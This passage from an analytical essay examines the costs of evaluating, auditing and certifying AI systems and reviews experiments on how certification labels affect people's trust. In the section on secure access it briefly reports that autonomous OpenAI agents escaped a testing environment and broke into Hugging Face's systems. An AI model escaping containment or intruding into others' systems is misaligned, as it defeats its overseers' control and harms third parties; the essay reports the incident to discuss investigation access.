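| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks | about $40,000 |

The cost of a run depends on the model, the software that turns it into an agent, and how much text it may process. A more expensive agent is not always better. On one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to run got 40% right, while another got 42% right for $171.

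These figures include automated grading but not the staff who prepare the tests and check the results. Most also cover only one attempt at each task. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, performance can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when an agent has to succeed at the same task eight times. The lower figure matters more to a company that plans to let an agent handle refunds every day. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

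Long tasks cost even more. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass over a benchmark of software problems that include images at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. In MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, a single run of one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

An assessor can save money by capping the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) a model may use on each task, but the cap can hide what the model is able to do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks that take a human about two hours, with an 80% success rate. With a cap of 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks that take a human about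 14 hours, at the same success rate. The cheaper test would therefore make a model that might help attackers seem safer than it is.

Evaluating a capability also gets cheaper if evaluators wait. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and promptly costs perhaps millions of dollars a year, but adds that running a model with a given capability soon gets much cheaper. By the time it does, many more people can use that capability, including those the evaluation was supposed to warn about.

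### Experts and secure access

Brundage and colleagues estimate that auditing a frontier developer could cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest assurance level, $1 million or more at the next, and several million dollars a year at the two highest. They describe these figures as loose and very uncertain.

The budget of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits, gives a rough check on the labour costs. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $464,000 per person per year including overheads. At that rate, the six person-months that METR spent inside Anthropic would cost about $230,000. This is well below $1 million, but it excludes the time Anthropic's own staff spent giving interviews, finding data and deciding what to redact.

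These estimates include no separate price for secure access, and the developer bears much of its cost. Auditors may need company computers, a room on the premises or an isolated system in which they can run tests without copying the model. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of such a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but it used only small models not in commercial use. The developer also takes a risk, because outsiders can use even ordinary access to a model to extract its training data or build a cheaper imitation (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

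An outside investigation can take little time if the investigators' access is narrow. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, which is at most 18 person-days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

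### Management certificates

Published cost estimates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, come mostly from companies that sell help with it. Vanta's *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification* puts an initial assessment at $3,000 to $10,000, setting up the system at $10,000 to $40,000, and the certification audit at $5,000 to $20,000. The total is $18,000 to $70,000, plus $3,000 to $10,000 a year for upkeep. Vanta sells compliance software, so it has an interest in making certification look affordable.

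The consultancy Elevate Consult estimates that a company with 50 to 200 employees pays $85,000 to $150,000 for its first certificate, and that the first year can cost up to $505,000 with outside help. The estimates differ mainly in how much preparation they include. A company that already has good information security procedures will probably pay closer to the lower one. Neither estimate covers testing the product itself.

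Audits cost small companies more relative to their size. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets the expected length of an audit. By its figures, which the accounting firm Sensiba reproduces, a developer with ten people working on AI needs 3.5 auditor days, while one with 175 needs nine. The smaller company therefore pays for nearly seven times as much auditing per person working on AI.

### Complying with the EU AI Act

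The costs of the AI Act's high-risk rules are still only forecast, because the rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats an earlier estimate that all providers of high-risk systems together would spend at most €100 million to €500 million a year on compliance, plus about €100 million on verification. The estimate assumes that harmonised standards exist for providers to follow. Without them, the Commission expected costs to rise by 34%, or €68 million to €204 million.

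The 34% estimate is probably too low. It comes from a survey in which 20% of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% expected a rise of 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. If the three groups are assigned increases of 80%, 65% and 35%, the average is 34% only when those who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out gives an average of 57%, which implies an extra cost of €113 million to €340 million.

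The Commission's original estimate also leaves out the cost of setting up a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) quoted the policy analyst Ben Mueller, who put that cost at hundreds of thousands of euros and included it in his own, higher estimate. Commission staff replied that including it would be misleading because most AI companies already had such a system. Leaving it out is reasonable when estimating the law's average cost, but it understates the cost to a new company that doesn't have a system yet.

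*Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), a price list from the British standards and certification body BSI, shows what providers that need an outside assessor might pay. BSI charges €6,535 to apply, €2,390 a day to assess quality management, and €4,356 a day, for at least three days, to examine technical documents, data and models. If the quality assessment took five days and the examination took three, these fees and the lowest annual management fee would total about €34,000, or about €29,000 for a small company after a 15% discount. The company's own preparation costs are extra. BSI was still seeking designation as a notified body when it published the list.

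### Delay and the penalty for disclosure

ISMS.online, another vendor of compliance software, says in *How Long Does ISO 42001 Certification Take on Average?* that most organisations take three to nine months to obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warned in May that the eighteen months left before the AI Act's first high-risk deadline gave companies less time than it seemed, because they would first have to audit their existing systems and prepare documents. Companies that want more predictable timing can pay BSI €10,925 a day for a "dedicated" review, two and a half times the standard rate.

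Buyers can also lose out by waiting for evidence. In an earlier example, a good scan reader raised the number of tumours a hospital found from 80 in every 100 to 92. If that hospital sees 100 tumours a year and waits nine months for a certificate, it will miss about nine tumours that the product would have helped it find. If the product turns out to be bad, the wait will have protected patients.

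The penalty for documenting a weakness is the hardest cost to estimate, because it depends on whether the company is sued or loses sales. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a risk a company has recorded but not fixed can hurt it more than one it never acknowledged.

Suppose a vendor thinks there is a 20% chance that its product misses small tumours unusually often. A study to find out would cost $60,000, and fixing the fault would cost $2 million. If the fault exists and the vendor never does the study, it expects to pay $1 million in compensation. If the vendor finds the fault and leaves it, a court that sees the study might award $5 million, so the vendor would have to fix any fault it found. Doing the study therefore costs the vendor $460,000 on average ($60,000 plus 20% of $2 million), while skipping it costs $200,000 (20% of $1 million). If the fault would do $10 million of harm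 to patients, the study is well worth doing, but the vendor saves an average of $260,000 by skipping it.

A confidential audit reduces the commercial part of this penalty, since competitors don't see the report. It may not remove the legal part, because a court can order the company to hand the report over. If every vendor had to do the study, none would gain an advantage by skipping it.

### The market for lemons

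Evidence is also worth paying for because, without it, good products can disappear from a market. The economist George Akerlof explained this in 1970 with used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons"), but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. That price is too low for owners of good cars, and some of them decide not to sell. The average car on the market is then worse, and buyers offer even less.

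The same could happen with scan readers. Suppose 60 of 100 products are sound, and a sound one is worth $100,000 to a hospital and an unsound one $20,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart should pay no more than $68,000. If a sound product costs $75,000 to supply and an unsound one $10,000, the vendors of sound products lose money and leave. Hospitals then realise that only unsound products remain and pay at most $20,000. Each lost sale of a sound product would have created $25,000 of value. A fully reliable certificate would restore those sales if it cost less than $25,000 per sale.

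This is the theory behind Papakonstantinou and colleagues' point that being careful doesn't pay when buyers discount every company's claims. In software, the damage may differ from what Akerlof described, because an extra copy costs little to supply. A vendor with a finished product will probably keep selling it but spend less on testing the next one. Reputation and guarantees also help buyers, though they work slowly when a missed tumour takes months to discover.

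### A fee that separates vendors

A few years after Akerlof, the economist Michael Spence showed how better sellers can distinguish themselves. In his example, employers could take a degree as a sign of ability, even if it taught nothing useful, as long as less able people found it too difficult or expensive to obtain. A signal works only if it is harder or more expensive to produce for those who lack the quality than for those who have it.

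A certification fee is the same for every vendor, but the chance of passing is not. A vendor that pays a fee c, passes with probability q and gains a benefit B from the certificate can expect to make

qB − c

A vendor should apply for certification if its expected gain, qB − c, is positive, where q is the probability that its product passes, B is the benefit of being certified, and c is the cost of applying. This requires c/B to be less than q. Only vendors with sound products apply when c/B lies between the pass rate of unsound products and that of sound ones.

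If a certificate is worth $1 million in extra profit, and the certifier passes 90% of sound products and 30% of unsound ones, any application fee between $300,000 and $900,000 will attract sound vendors and deter unsound ones. At $400,000, a sound vendor expects to gain $500,000 and an unsound one to lose $100,000. Only sound vendors then apply, so every certified product is sound even though the certifier's test is imperfect. This is the opposite of the adverse selection that undermined TRUSTe's website seals.

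A small firm with an equally sound product may gain only $200,000 from the certificate because it has fewer customers. Its expected benefit is $180,000, so it won't pay the $400,000 fee. No single fee would attract this firm and also deter large vendors of unsound products, because the firm would apply only if the fee were below $180,000, and those vendors apply at any fee below $300,000. Buyers who treat the lack of a certificate as a bad sign will then distrust the small firm because it is too small to justify the fee.

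A fee proportional to each vendor's likely benefit would work better. At 40% of the benefit, the large firm would pay $400,000 and the small one $80,000, and unsound vendors of either size would expect to lose money. The small firm needs a discount of more than 55% to apply, while BSI's discounts range from 10% to 20%. Certifiers would have to guess the benefit, perhaps from sales, and would have to stop large companies from applying through small subsidiaries.

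More accurate testing also helps. If the certifier passed only 5% of unsound products, large unsound vendors could expect a benefit of only $50,000, so a $100,000 fee would keep them out, and the small sound firm could still afford it. Better tests may cost more to run, but spending on them gives buyers information about the product, whereas a high fee for a weak test is mainly a deterrent.

Separation can also break down once buyers notice that every certified product is sound, because they may then value the certificate more. If its benefit to a large vendor rises above $1.33 million, unsound vendors will start to apply despite the $400,000 fee. The certifier then has to raise the fee or improve the test.

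### When another test is worth buying

More evidence is worth buying only if it could change a decision and the expected benefit of a better decision exceeds the evidence's cost. Suppose a hospital would gain $500,000 from a sound AI scan reader and lose $600,000 from an unsound one, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the product is sound. Buying it without a test is worth $60,000 on average. If the hospital uses a test that passes 90% of sound products and 30% of unsound ones, and buys only after a pass, the average rises to $198,000 before subtracting the cost of the test. The test is therefore worth up to $138,000 to the hospital, so it would be worth buying at a price of $60,000.

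Even a perfect test would be worth only $240,000 to this hospital, so it should not pay $1.5 million for expert review. Fifteen hospitals facing the same choice might pay for it together, because if the review made the test perfect, each would gain another $102,000, or about $1.53 million in total.

If the hospital would lose only $100,000 from an unsound product, perhaps because it could cancel the contract early, the test would be worth nothing. A product that failed the test would still have an 18% chance of being sound, and buying it would be worth about $6,000 on average, so the hospital would buy the product whatever the result.

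Assessors can also buy evidence in stages. By the 3/n rule, 300 cases without a failure are enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 100, and at $2 each they cost $600. A product that fails more often than that will probably fail during this stage, and the assessor can stop. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 would cost another $59,400, which is worth spending only if somebody's decision depends on the difference between the two rates. A decision about a tool that suggests meeting times probably doesn't depend on it.

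### Cheaper tests

Automation saves the most where people now read the results. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a test of a chat assistant in which one AI model played the customer and another judged the conversations. A full run of 108 scenarios took 12 minutes and cost $0.17, compared with an estimated $540 for a human evaluator. That estimate assumes a rate of $20 an hour, and at $150 an hour it would be $4,050.

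AI can also check the tests, which is useful because expensive tests may be faulty. In the original version of τ-bench, for example, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the average cost of having a model examine a test task at about $0.60.

If AI review of a test result also cost $0.60, reviewing 30,000 results would cost $18,000 instead of $1.5 million. The assessor would then have to find out how many failures the AI judge overlooks. Having experts recheck 1,000 randomly chosen results would cost $50,000, and even if they found no missed failures, up to 0.3% of the results could still be failures, which is 30 times the rate the test was meant to rule out. A better check is to show the judge 300 known failures, which experts could prepare for $50 each, or $15,000 in total. If the judge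 catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of failures like them, and the original limit on the failure rate hardly changes. The full test would cost $93,000. The assessor would give up protection against unfamiliar failures, which the judge may overlook because nobody thought to include them among the 300.

Running fewer cases works well for ranking models. The coalition's article describes how researchers cut MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. For agents, the best general method reduces the work by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. A shorter test that ranks models correctly may still be a poor measure of rare failures, since 100 cases without a failure cannot show that the failure rate is below 3%.

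More data or computing can sometimes replace deeper access. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying how far the auditor could see into a model, how many questions it could ask, and the size of the program that analysed the answers. For measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, extra questions and computing helped more than access. For detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for another, access was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, the first step into the model's internal layers mattered most. A developer that refuses access to its model's internals could therefore offer more questions instead in a fairness audit, but this would be a poor substitute if the auditor suspects manipulation. The fairness and manipulation audits used small models built for the study, so these trade-offs may differ for commercial systems.

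### Sharing the bill

A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark. The coalition's article proposes that they publish detailed results in a common format so that others can reuse them. Five hospitals that split the cost of a $60,000 test equally would pay $12,000 each. But each hospital would prefer to let the others pay, and an error in a shared test would mislead all five. Developers might also train their models on published test questions, which would inflate later results.

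Public funding avoids the problem of hospitals waiting for one another and could pay small firms' fees, but it isn't always good value. A $320,000 subsidy would cut the small firm's fee from $400,000 to $80,000, but the certificate is worth only $200,000 to the firm. If testing really costs $400,000, the subsidy makes sense only if hospitals and patients gain at least the other $200,000. If much of the fee is meant to deter unsound vendors, the certifier can charge the small firm less. Donations are another source of funding, though donors can have interests of their own. AVERI's donors include the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents.

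Purchasing rules create demand for audits and certification instead of funding their supply. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying frontier AI for uses such as health and defence. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, models AI certification on ENERGY STAR, a voluntary label for energy-efficient products used by some 1,700 manufacturers. But buyers can later see a product's energy use on their electricity bills, and most AI systems offer no equivalent check.

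A purchasing rule can also favour the wrong vendors. If it doubled the benefit of a certificate for everyone, the small sound firm would expect a benefit of $360,000 and still not pay a $400,000 fee, while the large unsound vendor would expect $600,000 and apply. Governments that require certificates therefore need to consider fees and pass rates too, or they will pay more for a weaker signal. They also can't use purchasing rules to influence developers that don't sell to them.

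Insurers could reward evidence with lower premiums. If an insurer expects $200,000 in claims from a hospital with an uncertified product and $120,000 from one with a certified product, it can offer the second hospital a discount of up to $80,000. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies while others sell special cover for it, and want governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow. Until then, a hospital may not know whether it is insured against such harm and has less reason to ask for a discount. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the ordinary risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer also has no financial reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim, such as a missed tumour that nobody traces to the software.

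Legal protection could offset the penalty for disclosure. NTIA suggests that certification might be the basis for a "safe harbour" that limits a company's liability. Vendors would then risk less by looking for faults, but injured patients might lose compensation. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. In the example of the small tumours, a narrower rule could protect a vendor that finds the fault, reports it and fixes it by a deadline, but not one that files the study away.

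## How people respond to certificates and disclosed evidence

Evidence about an AI system is wasted if people ignore it, and can do harm if they read too much into it. A certificate improves calibration when it leads people to trust good systems more than bad ones, by roughly the right amount. Most experiments on AI labels have tested only whether people trust a system more when it has a label. A few have also varied the system's quality, or the quality the label claimed, and these are more informative about calibration.

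### Labels on imaginary systems

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. The survey described high-stakes uses of AI, such as screening job applications, and low-stakes uses, such as recommending music. Labels significantly increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it in both kinds of scenario.

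de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with similar scenarios. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw a label for "trustworthy AI" with an explanation of what it meant, and others saw no label. The second experiment added a more detailed label that listed the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The third used the detailed label and included systems for university admissions, music and television series.

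Participants rated the system's competence ("cognitive trust"), its good intentions and integrity ("affective trust"), and their own intention to use it, all on seven-point scales. Compared with no label, the labels raised the average ratings by these amounts:

| Sample | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 people, mostly in Germany | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
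| 232 people, mostly in Germany | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| The same 232 people | Detailed | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| 846 people, nearly all in the UK | Detailed | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

The labels' effects were in the same direction across experiments but varied in size. The same simple label had more than twice the effect on cognitive trust in the second experiment as in the first, although the scenario was the same. Both experiments recruited participants through social media and direct messages. In the third, whose sample was meant to represent the British population, the detailed label had less than a third of its earlier effect on cognitive trust. This experiment probably gives the best estimate, and the effect is still substantial for a small picture and a paragraph of text. The researchers found no sign that higher stakes changed the label's effect.

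In an experiment published in 2024 by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, however, seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system. Trust rose only among people who trusted the institution that had issued the seal. The text beside the label may help explain why de Almeida and colleagues got different results. In their third experiment, they told participants that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system, which addresses many of the doubts a reader might have about an unfamiliar seal.

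Wischnewski and colleagues also asked participants what they expected from seals. Participants most wanted seals to verify the AI system itself, but this was the kind of seal they understood least.

### Why higher trust may not be better calibrated

None of these results shows that labels improve calibration. Suppose people expect an unlabelled job-screening system to judge 60% of applicants correctly, and a labelled one 75%. The label narrows the gap between trust and performance from 20 points to 5 if the labelled system is right 80% of the time, but widens it from 5 points to 20 if the system is right only 55% of the time. Participants would give the same answers in both cases. MyJob did not exist, so it had no actual accuracy to compare with their trust.

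Participants also could not work out how much a label should raise their trust, because the explanations in these experiments did not include how many bad products get the label. In the earlier example of 100 scan readers, a strict certifier's mark raised the chance that a product was sound from 60% to 82%, while a lax certifier's mark raised it only to 63%. An increase in trust of 0.77 points could therefore be too much if the scheme is lax, and an increase of 2.63 points could be too little if it is strict.

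A dishonest company could presumably get the same increase in trust by copying the label and its explanation, since participants had only the researchers' word that the system had earned the label. The experiments don't show whether the resulting trust is warranted.

The experiments do show that people pay attention to a label, which any certification scheme needs them to do. In the first and third experiments, the label had no detectable effect on people's intention to use the system beyond its effect on their trust. This is consistent with labels leading to trust and trust leading to use, but people answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so their intentions could also have influenced their trust ratings.

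### Spillover to unlabelled systems

A label can also affect products that do not have it. In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, each person rated two systems. One group saw a labelled system and then an unlabelled one, while the other group saw two unlabelled systems. The first group trusted the second system less than the other group did and was less inclined to use it.

The researchers told everyone that some AI systems have certification labels and that the unlabelled system had not received one. Both groups therefore had the same information about the unlabelled system, and the difference between them came from seeing a labelled system for comparison. The effect may be weaker in ordinary life, because products do not come with a notice that they lack a certificate.

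Whether this loss of trust improves calibration depends on which vendors apply for the label. In the market of 100 scan readers, an uncertified product has an 18% chance of being sound if every vendor applies, so people should trust it much less than the average product. If only half apply, the chance is 49%, which justifies a modest reduction in trust. If sound vendors are much less likely to apply than unsound ones, the chance could stay at 60%, and any loss of trust would be a mistake. A small firm that cannot afford certification would lose customers in all three cases.

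### Traffic-light labels

A label with several levels lets researchers test whether trust rises with the quality the label claims. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Each product had a red, yellow or green label, or no label. Participants learned that the colour showed how far the product met the EU's seven requirements. Half of the products also had an advertising slogan.

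Each participant rated 16 products, so the study compared each person's answers at different levels. Trust, acceptance and the intention to use the product all rose from red to yellow to green. Participants were also willing to pay more for the better-rated of two products. Pfeuffer measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The Bayes factor for trust had more than 200 digits, which rules out chance but doesn't show how much trust changed.

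This result is closer to calibration than the earlier ones, because trust that follows an accurate label also follows the quality behind it. But Pfeuffer assigned the colours to the products at random, so participants who preferred green products were responding to a label unrelated to the product, and they could not have known. People's trust can therefore vary with a label without varying with the product's quality. The experiment shows that a graded label can convey a difference in quality, provided an assessor has measured one.

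People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly responded more strongly to the labels, trusting green products more and red ones less. The same was true of people who trusted AI more in general. Pfeuffer is cautious about both findings because some participants rated red products so low that their ratings could hardly go lower.

The slogans had no effect, even for unlabelled products, so the experiment cannot show whether labels protect people from persuasive advertising. The colours also did not affect what people thought of the brands, though participants had seen each brand only once before they rated it.

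Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) had found the same pattern with labels for data security and privacy. Pfeuffer regards it as a bias, because people gave unknown products a middling rating without evidence. Within the experiment, though, a middling rating was the best estimate for an unlabelled product, because red, yellow and green were equally common.

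In a voluntary scheme, people who made the same guess and treated unlabelled products as yellow would usually trust them too much. Vendors would not display a red label, so most bad products would have no label. This is a good argument for Pfeuffer's conclusion that graded labels should be compulsory. Compulsory labels would also end the uncertainty about whether an unlabelled product had failed its assessment or never had one.

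### When a certified system performs badly

People who keep using a system gather their own evidence, which may confirm or contradict its certificate. A team led by Magdalena Wischnewski studied this in an online experiment that varied both certification and reliability. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of the team's paper of the same name, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations.

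People trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one before using it, with average ratings of 3.53 and 3.19. They were also less vigilant about the certified system (3.67 compared with 3.87). The experiment varied certification and reliability separately, so some certified systems were unreliable. The extra trust and reduced vigilance were therefore mistakes for some participants.

After people had used the system, its reliability was the strongest influence on both trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either. This is encouraging because it suggests that a certificate does not stop people from noticing how well a system performs. But the participants could see how well the system performed within a single session. A hospital may not discover a missed tumour for months, and its staff could remain too trusting and too relaxed until then.

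The certificate did have an indirect effect after use. When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, and this disappointment reduced their trust. RC Trust (2026), the research centre some of the team belong to, concludes that certificates raise expectations beyond what they can guarantee. OwnYourAI presents the disappointment as a danger for companies that use certificates. But it may help calibration, because people should trust an unreliable system less, and a sharp disappointment lowers their trust faster. It becomes a problem if trust falls too far, or if people start to doubt certificates on other systems that work well.

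Certification also made people more likely to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right, especially when the system was unreliable overall. The summary calls this more appropriate reliance, but the result covers only one of the two ratios described earlier. People might have accepted more wrong advice as well, as the radiologist in the earlier example did after she saw a label, in which case their trust would not be better calibrated.

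### A market with bad systems in it

Buyers usually have to choose between several systems as well as decide how far to trust one. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, using an experiment based on the theory of markets for lemons. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, ten about whether to approve a loan and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They then learned whether the answer was right, and earned 10 pence if it was.

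Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants did not know how many. The ten systems were replaced after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

The researchers also varied what people could see about each system:

- With **no disclosure**, people saw only the systems' names.
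- With **partial disclosure**, they saw an accuracy figure for each system. All good systems had a high figure, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a product can do well on a benchmark and badly in use.
- With **full disclosure**, they also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which exposed the remaining bad ones.

Each group with no disclosure or partial disclosure had 50 people. Only one group, of 30 people, had full disclosure, and it was in the market with nine bad systems.

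Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. A person who wants to earn as much as possible should delegate whenever the AI is likely to do better than that. With six bad systems and partial disclosure, for example, six systems have a high accuracy figure, of which four are good and two are bad. Choosing one of them at random gives a (4 × 90% + 2 × 15%) ÷ 6 = 65% chance of a right answer. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

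| Bad systems out of ten | No disclosure | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 90% |

People should always delegate when there are three bad systems. When there are six, they should delegate only if they can see the accuracy figures, and when there are nine, only under full disclosure.

Participants adapted to their market much less than they ideally would have. Across the groups with no disclosure and partial disclosure, they delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. Ideally, they would have always delegated in the best market and never in the worst, a difference of 100 percentage points, but their rate changed by only 27. Feedback after every decision did not help much. When asked how many systems were bad, participants guessed too high in the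 market with three and too low in the other two, and their guesses hardly improved over time.

The accuracy figures had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, but they changed which systems people chose. Without the figures, people picked bad systems about as often as if they had chosen at random. People who saw the figures chose almost as well as possible in the market with three bad systems, but in the market with six they still picked a bad one about 15 percentage points more often than someone who made full use of the figures would have.

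Better choices led to more right answers. In the market with three bad systems, people got about 3.6 more answers right out of 30 when they saw the accuracy figures than when nothing was disclosed. In the market with six, they got about 2.4 more right, which almost made up for the doubling of bad systems. In the market with nine, the gain was 0.8, which could be due to chance. Full disclosure in that market added about nine right answers.

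Of all these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence that disclosure can improve calibration, because the systems really differed and people moved from worse ones to better ones. Disclosure helped people tell systems apart, but it didn't help them judge whether to use an AI system at all. With nine bad systems, many who saw the accuracy figures would have done better answering without the AI.

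The bad systems were also worse than most real products would be. Every question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time, and a system that is right 15% of the time does worse than that. Real products may differ by a few percentage points, and people would probably gain less from information about such small differences.

### Why informed people kept deciding for themselves

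Under full disclosure, people could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, and they almost always avoided the bad ones. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. According to Erlei and colleagues, this cost them 147 of the experiment's coins on average, equivalent to about five right answers out of 30.

The group's small size cannot explain the result. The margin of error would be largest if every participant had either always delegated or never done so, and even then it would be about 18 points, so the true figure would still be well below 100%.

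Erlei and colleagues suggest several explanations, which the experiment did not test separately. Risk aversion, one of these explanations, does not fit the way people were paid. A right answer earned the same amount whoever gave it, so even someone who strongly dislikes risk would do better with a 90% chance of being paid than a 55% chance. People's self-rated willingness to take risks also did not predict how often they delegated.

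Overconfidence is more plausible. Participants would have done better deciding alone only if they were right more than 90% of the time, and some may have believed they were. People who said they were more familiar with the tasks did delegate less. Others may have preferred to stay in control, or may have suspected that the figures left something out. Keeping control also cost them little, since the five lost answers were worth about 50 pence. Someone with a real lesion might be more willing to give up control, or less willing.

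Another possibility is that seeing so many bad systems lowered participants' opinion of AI in general. The researchers tested full disclosure only where nine of the ten systems were bad. A group with full disclosure and only three bad systems would show whether this was the cause.

Training does not necessarily solve the problem. Erlei and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists made better decisions with an AI's help when its prediction was confident, but did not adjust properly when it was uncertain. In another, doctors who perform endoscopies combined an AI's advice with their own judgement much as probability theory recommends. Both groups used a single system of known quality, which is easier than choosing among several on the market.

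### What experts and lay people want from a certificate

People will misjudge a certificate if it covers less than they assume. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users about what they expect from certification. Lay users viewed it more favourably than experts did. Both groups wanted independent certifiers and more transparency, but they differed over which details to publish. To prevent fraud, experts preferred technical safeguards, while lay users put more weight on legal ones.

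The two groups also disagreed about when to recheck a system, with experts wanting a new check after updates and lay users preferring an annual one. The experts' argument is stronger when software changes often. If a system is updated every two weeks, as in the earlier example, a lay user who relies on an annual check would be much too confident by the end of the year. The study included only 30 interviews, so it can show what reasons people give but not how common each view is.

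In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) examined which features of a certification scheme make AI seem more trustworthy to users. For high-risk uses, certifying the AI application itself had more effect than certifying the company's development process or its AI management. For low-risk uses, certifying the company's AI management had the most effect. How often certification took place and which criteria it used had a moderate effect. Codes of conduct and self-certification made almost no difference.

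These preferences are reasonable, but they can improve calibration only if people can tell the types of certificate apart. This is often difficult with real marks. For example, few shoppers would know to look for the four-digit number beside a CE mark.

### Label features that help people tell systems apart

The evidence best supports showing each product's measured performance beside that of its competitors. In the market experiment, these figures shifted people's choices from bad systems to good ones, even though a third of the bad systems had misleadingly high figures. The benefit varied with the market and was too small to detect when nearly all the systems were bad. A certifier entering a new market with many poor products would therefore need a stricter test, so that fewer of those products could display a good figure.

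Indirect evidence supports using grades. Pfeuffer's participants followed them closely, and similar labels have worked in markets where inspectors measured something real. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that displaying hygiene grades led customers to choose cleaner restaurants and restaurants to improve. They also cite research on health care, where public report cards changed patients' choices but led some providers to be more selective about whom they treated, which can improve a score without improving the care. AI vendors could similarly seek assessment only for the easiest uses of their products.

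It is less clear that labels should include a list of principles. In the MyJob experiments, adding the list raised cognitive trust by 0.55 points and affective trust by 0.41 points over the simple label, although it included no information about how well the system had met the principles. If good and bad products display the same list, it will raise trust in both. A list of what the assessor did and did not check would fit in the same space and could lower trust where appropriate, but these experiments did not test one.

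Describing a weakness in words does not reliably make people more cautious. Ventura and colleagues warned people that small changes to an image could alter an AI's assessment of a skin lesion, but the warning made no detectable difference to trust compared with the same introduction without it. People do seem to have noticed the warning, scoring 3.99 out of 5 on questions checking this, compared with 3.40 in the other groups. But they had only one system to judge and no way of knowing whether others were more stable. A weakness may be easier to interpret when it is given as a number beside the same measure for a competing product.

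An experiment could test how a certificate affects calibration by using one with known error rates. Researchers could create 100 simulated AI scan readers, 60 of them sound, and certify 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the others. Participants would learn these rates and estimate the chance that particular products were sound. The right answers would be 82% for certified products and 18% for uncertified ones. If people answered 75% and 55%, they would be slightly too cautious about certified products and far too trusting of uncertified ones. A study of certified products alone would miss that overtrust. Participants could then use the products, with feedback delayed for some, so that researchers could measure how long the overtrust lasts.

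## Whether trust in institutions can replace direct judgement

A hospital that can't judge a scan reader could leave the judging to institutions, and so could a patient who doesn't know that the hospital uses one. Certifiers, auditors and regulators would examine AI systems, and everyone else would trust the results. The argument for this arrangement has four premises:

1. A person can justifiably trust a system by trusting those who examined it.
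2. Making a company's conduct checkable improves it.
3. What assessors certify is what people need to know.
4. Calibrated trust is the right aim.

Each premise has a good defence and a serious objection, and most of them survive only with conditions attached.

### Trusting those who examined the system

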